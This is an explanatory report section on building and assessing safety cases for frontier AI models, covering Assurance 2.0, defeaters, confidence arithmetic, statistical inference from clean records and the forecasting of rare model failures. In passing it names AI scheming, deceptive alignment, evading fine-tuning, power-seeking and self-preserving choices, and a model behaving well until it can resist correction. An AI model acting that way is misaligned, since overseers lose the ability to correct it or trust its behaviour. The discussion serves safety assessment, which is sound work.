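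The decomposition in the table is incomplete. If a neighbour's fireplace shares the chimney, all three sub-claims can be true and the tenants can still be poisoned. To make the step deductive, the landlord has to add a side-claim that the sub-claims cover every way carbon monoxide can get in. She can support the side-claim with evidence or leave it as an open assumption. When developers divide a safety claim by hazard, the side-claim is that they have found every hazard and considered the hazards in combination. Nobody can yet support that side-claim for a general-purpose model with unknown uses.

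Early in a project, many steps in a safety argument will be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software should then insert a side-claim amounting to "something missing here", with no evidence under it, so that work can continue while the gap stays visible. They also recommend writing up recurring reasoning, such as what makes a test campaign sound, once and separately from any particular case. Reviewers can then examine this "theory" thoroughly, and developers can reuse it. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that assurance methods for AI lack the theories needed to assure its behaviour adequately.

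### Defeaters and residual doubts

A deductive argument can still have false premises, so the developer also has to search for defeaters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. A second meter in the bedroom shows carbon monoxide.
- An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. Nobody has calibrated the engineer's gauge for six years.
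- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence and attacks the inference from it. The gauge was accurate, but the boiler was at half power.

Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. One open question about a gauge therefore leaves the landlord's whole case unsupported. She can refute the defeater with an argument backed by its own evidence. If the defeater is right, she has to change the boiler or her safety argument. She may accept any small doubt that remains as a residual doubt, but only knowingly and after judging the risk. The number of residual doubts matters as well as their size. Several hundred minor warnings from a program that checks code are more worrying than a few dozen.

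The search could go on for ever, so Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a stopping point from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) reasons that knowing for certain that a system is safe would require omniscience, so people can reach well-justified belief at best. A belief is indefeasible when its holders have dealt with doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. The landlord might accept that the alarm's battery could die between monthly tests, but she could not accept having no idea whether the alarm works.

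Eliminative argumentation is an older, related approach in which confidence grows as people list reasons for doubt and eliminate them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by John Goodenough and colleagues to report the result as a pair of numbers, where "8|10" means that the team has resolved eight of the ten doubts in the argument. The pair is a count and should not be read as a probability of 80%. Nobody has defined how much confidence each resolved doubt adds, and a trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one. A team that lists only four doubts and resolves them all scores 4|4, which looks better than the 8|10 of a team that searched harder.

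Bloomfield and Rushby also propose counter-cases, in which a separate team builds an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim, for example that the boiler is dangerous. This team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. A team working in complete isolation may attack an argument nobody made, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the original case and turning its claims into sources of doubt. In 2020 they presented counter-cases as a new idea that still needed evaluation.

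### How much a passed test is worth

Evidence can agree with a claim and still give almost no reason to believe it. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Testers give the model a set of hacking tasks and it fails them, so it passes the safety test. Call the claim C and the passed test E. Then P(E|C) is the chance that the model passes if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the chance that it passes if the claim is false.

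Philosophers have devised many confirmation measures, which express how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby favour one by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means the evidence does little to separate the two. The table compares a test that uses clumsy prompting, which often fails to reveal that a model is capable, with a test run by people who are good at drawing out hidden ability. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

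| | Clumsy test | Searching test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the model cannot hack | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a pass if it can | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim measure | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | 60% | 90% |

The developer would report the same result in both columns. A reader who sees only "the model passed" cannot tell weak evidence from strong.

High confidence after the test doesn't show that the test was good evidence either. If the developer was already 95% sure of the claim, the clumsy test raises that to only about 97%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use a confirmation measure to decide whether evidence belongs in the case, and only afterwards use the probability of the claim given the evidence to state confidence in the claim.

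Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which engineers decide whether each test result is correct. If engineers validated the oracle extensively on the previous version of a system but the requirements have since changed a little, that validation provides no evidence about how the oracle handles the changed part. Without further evidence, they put the measure at zero. AI developers face the same problem whenever they apply an evaluation validated on one model to its successor.

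A second piece of evidence likewise helps most when, if the claim were false, the first piece would give little reason to expect it. Rerunning the hacking tasks with the same prompts adds very little, because everyone already knows roughly how they will come out. A different team using different methods could get a surprising result, so a pass from that team is stronger evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers into these formulas for most purposes and prefer judgements of low, medium or high. They set no threshold for sufficient evidence. For frontier AI, P(E|not C) is the difficult quantity to estimate, because it depends on how often a dangerous model would pass the test. A developer could train a model to conceal a skill and count how often the test misses it, but a future model might conceal the skill in some other way.

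### How small doubts add up

A case with thirty sub-claims, each of which the assessors believe with 99% confidence, sounds secure. But the top claim needs all thirty to be true. Each carries a 1% doubt, and the doubt about the whole can be as large as the sum, 30%, which leaves a guaranteed confidence of only 70%. In general:

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about the parts)

If the sub-claims are independent, the assessors can multiply their confidence in each instead, and 0.99 to the thirtieth power is about 74%. If the thirty were either all true or all false, the answer would be 99%. Summing the doubts gives the lowest figure because it allows for the worst case, in which no two sub-claims are false at once, so that figure is a valid minimum however the sub-claims are related. Barrett, Fox and colleagues mistakenly state that the sum assumes independence; only the multiplication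 does. The sum also includes doubts about side-claims.

Both calculations penalise thoroughness. A developer who splits one vague claim into five careful ones adds five places for doubt, and the calculated confidence usually falls even if the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby at first let assessors compensate by adjusting the figures by hand. In December 2025, their paper *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* withdrew the general recommendation of both methods, because they always produce very low confidence at the top of a large case and barely respond to the structure of the argument.

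The new arithmetic takes account of why a claim has several sub-claims. If two unrelated inspections each miss a fault one time in ten, both will miss it about one time in a hundred, so a second inspection should raise confidence, but the old arithmetic lowered it. Where every sub-claim is a separate requirement, the doubts still accumulate. The report also adds a sixth block, for a defeater that states the exact opposite of a claim.

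Many safety engineers distrust all such calculations. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, altered the inventors' own examples, and found that every proposal could give implausible results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that Assurance 2.0 applies numbers only after people have checked the logic and argued over the doubts. By their own assessment, their new method survives Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

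Both verbal and numerical statements of confidence can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) argues that no single measurement can express confidence in an assurance case. Numerical estimates are more useful for comparing two versions of an argument, or for finding where more evidence would help most, than for telling a chief executive how safe a model is.

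### The cyber-misuse trial

Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI on paper. They used a template that Goemans and colleagues had published for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this into a claim about conventional attacks, which testers can examine, and a claim about novel attacks. Testers can't test for novel attacks because nobody has thought of them yet, so the template relies on watching for them after release.

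The study expanded this part of the argument with a hypothetical example in which someone uses AI to launch a new type of attack. The developer claims that it can detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. A side-claim is that each stage follows the last without delay. The example includes two defeaters for the evidence. Novel attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, and executives under commercial pressure may not follow an emergency procedure that worked well in a drill.

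The authors gave the seven components of this fragment (three claims resting on evidence and four side-claims) illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gave a confidence of about 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the guaranteed confidence was zero. The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% for the fragment. The fragment is a small part of the whole case, and 95% would probably not be enough for the most serious harms.

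Bloomfield and Rushby's later change of method does not fix this argument, because detection, revision and shutdown are successive stages, and none of them is a second route to safety. But the fragment is stricter than it needs to be. A team that took two days to detect an attack and three to revise the case could still meet the seven-day limit, yet the calculation would count the late detection as a failure. An argument based on the total time would allow some delay in individual stages.

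The study also examined where such probabilities should come from, because experts' estimates vary and outsiders cannot easily repeat them. It adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The study replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had stayed consistent between rounds.

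Barrett, Fox and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. On this set, its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they were closer to how often events happened. The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

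They then asked it how likely eight defeaters from the template were to hold up:

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reason not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
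| Developers have limited sight of enhancements to the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and evades fine-tuning | 19% |

Across ten repeat runs, the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points. The estimates are therefore reproducible, as the authors wanted, but this is weak evidence that they are right. All 50 "experts" are copies of one model, so they share its gaps whatever job titles they receive, and giving consistent instances extra weight favours one that is consistently wrong. Good calibration is also limited evidence of skill, because a forecaster who gives the same average probability to every question can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Whether a company's executives would shut down a profitable model is also a very different question from those about public events on Metaculus. The authors expect a mixture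 of people and models to do better.

They expected developers to remove or reduce most of the eight defeaters with further work, and proposed a way to decide which to tackle first. Doubts about the logic come first, followed by doubts that would force large changes. They score the rest by adding the probability that the defeater holds up to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it. In their example, the doubt about slow detection scored 1.38 and ranked above the doubt about reluctant executives, which scored 0.85. But the gains hardly affected the scores, because they were only 0.08 and 0.03, while the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.65. They suggested adjusting the weights. Multiplying probability by impact, as risk assessors commonly do, would fix this more directly.

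The hardest problem the authors met was circular. The developer relies on monitoring because testers cannot foresee novel attacks, but monitoring may also miss something novel. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk behind this residual doubt, which the developer cannot do without knowing what the attacks might be. The authors suggest relying more on resilience, and they propose a new category, contextual doubt, for outside conditions that the developer does not control.

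### Doubts nobody raised, and who goes looking

A safety case can record only the doubts that somebody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts nobody knows about. Read strictly, that standard rules out every case for a frontier model, but a looser reading requires a diligent search and an honest belief that no important doubts remain. The looser standard works tolerably well in aviation, where investigators have learned from decades of accidents what to look for. It is much less useful for a system without precedent, because people have little basis for judging when the search is complete.

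The checklist from Barrett, Fox and colleagues shows the limit of recording doubts. It covers circular reasoning, attackers with undisclosed tools and clashes between safety cases, all of which developers can investigate. It also includes an item on acknowledging unknown unknowns. A developer can tick that item without learning anything, although the suggested response, a formal plan for monitoring, is sensible.

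Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. No developer understands a large neural network that well, so Assurance 2.0 may suit the guard around a model better than the model itself. For now, the main use of applying Assurance 2.0 to the model may be to show exactly which claims lack support.

Confirmation bias makes the search worse. The people who know a model best usually work for the company that wants to release it, and they may choose hacking tasks so difficult that even a dangerous model would fail. Confirmation measures help a little, because a developer who uses them has to ask how a dangerous model would have scored. Barrett, Fox and colleagues rely mainly on a division of labour. The developer argues as strongly as possible for safety, and opponents try to break the argument. The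 first opponents are members of the developer's own team, followed by colleagues who did not work on the case and finally outsiders. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a trial in which the biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out. They report that outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch, and that a participant attributed the discovery to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe.

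A court also has a judge, and its rules require each side to disclose evidence. An AI company chooses its challengers and decides what they may see, unless a regulator or a contract requires otherwise. We can't expect the biases to cancel if one side controls the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They say his complaint fits the way AI researchers have been using safety cases.

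### The complaint from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, at the University of York, think the frontier AI field has adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Advocates justify safety cases by their record in nuclear power and aviation, but that record only supports using them for AI if developers also adopt the methods behind it.

The York authors' main objection is that most published work on frontier AI judges whether a model is safe to release by testing it once it is finished. Aircraft engineers base their safety argument on decisions made throughout design and manufacture, and a test flight without a crash is a small part of it. A safety case for a model should likewise cover the choice of training data, the architecture, the organisation's culture and what happens after release. The York authors particularly object to a suggestion that arguments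 from culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think a more capable and opaque model needs a safer organisation around it.

The York authors also criticise the arguments themselves. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues filled this gap with a chain of sub-claims and side-claims, identified two serious defeaters and calculated a confidence of 17%. Their result supports the York authors' point that the missing argument mattered.

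The York authors also find hazard analysis thin because it concentrates on catastrophes. One influential paper sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model trained towards a badly specified goal may do harm at any scale, and the York authors ask whether this becomes a hazard only when the expected losses pass that threshold, and who decides. They propose that developers identify hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the others and record what remains, with a named person responsible for accepting it. Their worked example covers deceptive alignment (where a model only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, it sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards.

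Part of this criticism applies more to practice than to the method. Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2020 that assurance should begin at the earliest stages of design, and the York authors acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. OpenAI now describes a safety review that takes place before employees use a model, which is earlier than a release decision but still after the model exists.

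Evidence from development is useful, but for now it cannot replace testing for AI as it does in aviation, where an engineer can calculate the effect of thickening a wing spar. A developer who removes weapons research from the training data has good reason to expect a less dangerous model, but has to test it to find out how much less dangerous it is.

The York proposal is less demanding than Assurance 2.0 about the risks that remain. It gives the example of work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that cut a measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggests the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby would require evidence that the remaining risk is negligible. Even a rate of one in a thousand would mean a thousand incidents in a million tasks, and the measured rate may not hold outside the test.

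British safety law uses a different standard. The developer must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The York authors recognise that a possible existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity, and believe this standard eases the problem, but they do not show how. If the loss really has no upper limit, no finite effort to prevent it is disproportionate, and the developer is never allowed to stop reducing the risk.

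## Inferring future safety from past evidence

Developers often argue that a system will be safe because it has been safe so far. Statisticians can calculate how strongly a record without failures supports that argument, but their calculations need assumptions that often don't hold for frontier AI.

### The rule of three

Suppose a factory exposes 3,000 carbon monoxide alarms to the gas and every one of them sounds. The alarms may still have a small failure rate. If each fails with probability p, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000, so any higher failure rate would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. This gives the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The three is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.)

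The 95% means that alarms with a failure rate above the bound would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the factory already knew about its alarms. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

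Under this rule, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of testing. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, at RAND, calculated that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Western aviation regulators accept evidence that software developers followed good practice, rather than asking for a statistical demonstration that the software meets this limit. An AI developer would need 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to show from the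 record alone that a model meets Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that somebody notices every failure. A tester may learn little more from a thousand nearly identical prompts than from one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assessors can drop the assumption of independence if they include their doubts about it in the calculation. But if an assessor rules out the possibility that a system is fault-free, a long enough run without failures can reduce confidence that its failure rate is low. Even a rare fault should show up in the end, so an endless clean run suggests that the tests all resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability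 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this problem disappears when the assessor allows some chance that the system is fault-free. Its example is a nuclear reactor's protection system, simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it has no faults.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Someone deciding whether to keep a system running wants to know whether it will fail in the next year. The rule of three is little help, because a system that fails at a rate of 3/n has only a 5% chance of surviving another n uses. To say more, the assessor has to use what people knew before the trials began.

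Bayesian inference estimates future safety from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which the assessor updates as results come in. The prior is hard to justify. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n uses without failure, the chance that the next n are also without failure is about 50%. That figure depends largely on the starting assumption, which is hard to defend.

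Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, require only one prior judgement, which can be called t: the assessor's confidence, before operation starts, that the system has no faults of the relevant kind and so will never fail. The assessor assumes nothing about how bad the system is if it does have faults, and takes whichever possibility gives the gloomiest prediction. The calculation has four steps:

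1. Suppose the system has faults and fails with probability q on each use. Its chance of surviving n uses is (1 − q)^n. Call this x, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Its chance of surviving 2n uses is x².
2. Allow for the possibility that the system has no faults. The overall chance of surviving the first n uses is t + (1 − t)x, and the chance of surviving all 2n is t + (1 − t)x².
3. Divide the second by the first. The result is the chance that the next n uses are clean, given that the first n were: (t + (1 − t)x²) / (t + (1 − t)x).
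4. Find the x that makes this fraction smallest. Spreading the doubt over several values of x cannot push the answer any lower, so the worst single value is the worst case of all.

The minimum is 2√t / (1 + √t), which is 0.83 when t is 0.5 and 0.97 when t is 0.9. Before the system had run, the assessor could guarantee only t, so in the first case the clean record has raised the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.83.

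The result does not depend on the number of uses, so ten clean uses support the same confidence in the next ten as a million do in the next million. A very bad system would already have failed, and a nearly perfect one will probably keep working, so the most worrying system lies between them. With t at 0.5, that system had a 41% chance of surviving the record so far. This means it fails about once in 1,100 uses if the record is 1,000 clean uses, and about once in 1.1 million if the record is a million. The worst credible failure rate therefore falls in proportion to the number of clean uses.

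The same reasoning covers future periods that are longer or shorter than the past one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how much prior confidence an assessor needs in each case:

| Future use, as a multiple of past clean use | t needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
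| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

As the last row shows, a clean record barely changes confidence in a prediction about a period 100 times as long.

Bootstrapping means starting small and using each mishap-free period to justify a larger one. For example, the operator of a fleet of driverless vehicles wants 95% confidence of no mishaps and starts with t at 0.92, so that each mishap-free period supports five times as much future driving. With a fixed fleet, two mishap-free months support the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and a mishap-free year supports only about another year and a half. A sudden expansion shortens the supported period further. If the factory quadruples its output after five years, for example, that period falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes three more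 mishap-free years to recover.

An AI service can grow faster than a car factory. If total use keeps doubling at regular intervals, the same operator's horizon never exceeds about 2.6 of those intervals, no matter how many years pass without a failure.

### What the guarantee depends on

This inference holds only if the system and its use stay the same. The calculation uses the same x for the past and the future, so it assumes that a faulty system is as likely to fail next year as it was last year. If those probabilities can differ, the worst case is a faulty system that was certain to survive the past and is certain to fail in the future. The guarantee then drops back to t, so the clean record adds nothing. A model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would be such a system.

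More ordinary changes also make past evidence a poor guide to future safety. Bishop and colleagues point out that summer driving is poor evidence about winter driving. They expect the condition to hold for vehicles doing a well-understood job in a controlled place, such as a heavy truck in an open-cast mine. For cars on public roads, they expect it to hold only for short periods between upgrades. General-purpose AI models are more like the cars, because developers update them often and customers keep finding new uses for them.

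Choosing a value for t, the starting confidence, is another problem. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test a theory that starts from such confidence, because critical software is supposed to have too few remaining faults for anyone to judge a standard by counting them. High expectations of software have been wrong before. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

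For a large language model, t is close to zero for almost any useful definition of failure. The argument also no longer holds after a single failure, because that proves the system has faults. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early operation, when a mishap ought to cause alarm, but their method can't be used to work out how confidence should recover afterwards.

The method is better suited to the guard around a model. Bishop and colleagues suggest that safety monitors for vehicles in simple surroundings could be simple enough to have a high chance of being fault-free. One example is a monitor that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle approaching too fast. The hard physical limits on RobotCorp's robots might also qualify. An assessor could plausibly defend a t of 0.9 for such a mechanism and use months of operation without failure as evidence that it will be safe for the next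 few months.

Assessors can also replace "no faults" with a claim that the failure rate is below some very small bound. The worst-case prediction is then always that the true rate equals the bound. If the bound is 1 in 1,000, even a billion uses without a failure will not lower it, so the assessor needs other evidence, such as further verification, to justify a lower one.

Early in a system's life, the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put a simple upper bound on the probability of an accident at the next use:

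(chance the claim is right × claimed failure rate) + (chance it is wrong × worst failure rate if it is wrong)

Suppose a manufacturer claims one failure in a billion uses. An assessor is 99% sure of the claim but thinks the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the claim is false. The assessor's upper bound on the chance of failure per use is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so showing an even lower failure rate with the same 99% confidence would barely change the bound.

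A clean record reduces this risk slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. The worst-case estimate falls to 1 in 10,000 only after about 1,000 clean uses. Strigini (2025) suggests a quicker way to reduce the risk, which is to add a backup claim about what would still be true if the main claim were false. In his example, a system has a 90% chance of failing only once in ten million uses, but otherwise might fail once in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000. If the developer could show that the failure rate would be no worse than 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim were false, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. A frontier developer that has spent all its effort on arguing that a model is trustworthy might therefore gain more from showing how little damage an untrustworthy one could do.

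### When a new system replaces the old one

Strictly speaking, a new version of a system has no record, but many industries let its maker rely on the old version's record. The US medical device regulator has a simplified route for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much such arguments can support when people think, but do not know, that the new software is better.

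Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who knows something about an old system's failure rate and has confidence c that the new system's rate is no higher. The new system then passes n tests. They calculate the highest average failure rate consistent with the assessor's prior knowledge, this confidence and the test results.

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case average failure rate for the new system is 11%. The 1% and 10% doubts add up because, in the worst case, the new system always fails if either belief is wrong. Ten tests without a failure bring the figure down to about 0.5%, and 1,000 bring it to just over 0.1%. No number of further tests takes it below 1 in 1,000, because both beliefs would still be true if the old system's failure rate were just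 under 1 in 1,000 and the new system's were the same.

This floor disappears if the old system may have been fault-free. With 50% confidence that it was, and 90% confidence that the new one is no worse, there is at least a 40% chance that both are fault-free. Then 10,000 tests without a failure lower the worst-case average to about 1 in 27,000, and more tests keep lowering it. If the two confidences added up to 100% or less, the chance that both are fault-free could be zero, and the floor would return.

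Littlewood and colleagues prove that even when an assessor is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one, it is too optimistic to start from everything believed about the old system and update on the new system's test results. In one of their examples, the old system's failure rate averages about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, this approach gives an average of roughly 1 in 112,000 for the new system, while the true worst case is about 1 in 38,000. The difference arises because the improvement may have affected only the worst possibilities, turning systems that tests would have caught into systems just good enough to pass. Tests without a failure then rule out less than they would have for the old system.

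Someone still has to choose a value for c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had stated it as a number. For a bug fix they suggest 0.5 as a cautious choice, because programmers improve a program more often than they damage it. Even 0.5 is hard to justify for the successor to a frontier model, because developers train the new model to be more capable, and it may be worse on the property that matters for safety, as GPT-6.1 Astra was on deception.

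Littlewood and colleagues believe that the same mathematics applies to an old system in a new setting that people think is no harsher. Engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 because they believed the new setting was no harsher. They were wrong, and Ariane 5's control system, as first built, was certain to destroy the rocket.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to driverless vehicles that move to a setting that seems easier. In its numerical example, 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting support 84% confidence in the safety claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 90%, and adding more hardly raises it further. This limit depends on the assessor's prior judgements, including 90% confidence that the vehicle is no less safe in the new setting. To raise the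 limit, a developer would have to study how the two settings differ.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in a language model

A tester who records only whether each answer was acceptable misses how likely each prompt is to produce an unacceptable one. Two prompts may both produce a refusal when tested, yet one might produce dangerous instructions once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences in probability to predict failures that have not yet happened.

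They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels:

1. Draw a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's own probabilities for a particular answer.
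2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare such a score is in the sample. Under fairly general conditions, the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. With 1,000 queries, testers can see how the risk grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The extended line predicts the top 0.001%, which is roughly the worst query to expect among 100,000.

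The forecast also gives the chance of at least one bad answer, which can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If every query had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, a million queries would almost certainly produce at least one.

For the main experiments, a separate model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, meaning the models before their final training as assistants. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict for 90,000. They were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler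 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were far from precise, with an average error across all settings of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so errors that large often made little practical difference.

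Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku checked full sampled answers to 10,000 queries for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Other forecasts covered how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options under different instructions from the businesses using it. Those forecasts were fairly accurate, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

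This method can predict rarer failures than the rule of three, under which 1,000 queries without a bad answer show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. However, it assumes that the straight line continues. Jones and colleagues tested this for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the sample, while language models handle billions of queries a day. They describe the remaining gap as slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is twice as far on that plot as they tested, and the line is based on ten points.

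A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also forecasts the worst case on unseen queries. It splits 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% for a simulated deployment. Because the deployment set is little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, the forecast's success is weak evidence that the method can extrapolate by a factor of a million.

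Each forecast also applies to only one model and one source of queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change, though they note that attackers may adapt to a model and that users find new applications as models improve. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment so that the sample reflects real use. Each new model requires its own forecast, because further training can change every elicitation probability at once. A developer can use the method before release, once the model exists, but not to decide whether to train it.

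### Extrapolating from one model to the next

Developers need a quantity that has changed regularly from one model to the next to predict anything about a model that does not yet exist. The best-known is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

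METR has used the trend in this measure to extend a safety judgement from one model to another. It had concluded that modest improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of human control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that this conclusion still held. It found no critical change in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools, and the model's estimated time horizon of 162 minutes (uncertainty range 75 to 350 minutes) was in line with the trend.

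Arguing that a new AI model is safe because its predecessor was safe resembles the replacement argument of Littlewood and colleagues, except that the new model is expected to be more capable and hence potentially more dangerous. The developer must therefore show that the model has not advanced far enough to matter, which requires a measurement good enough to tell whether it is still on the trend set by earlier models.

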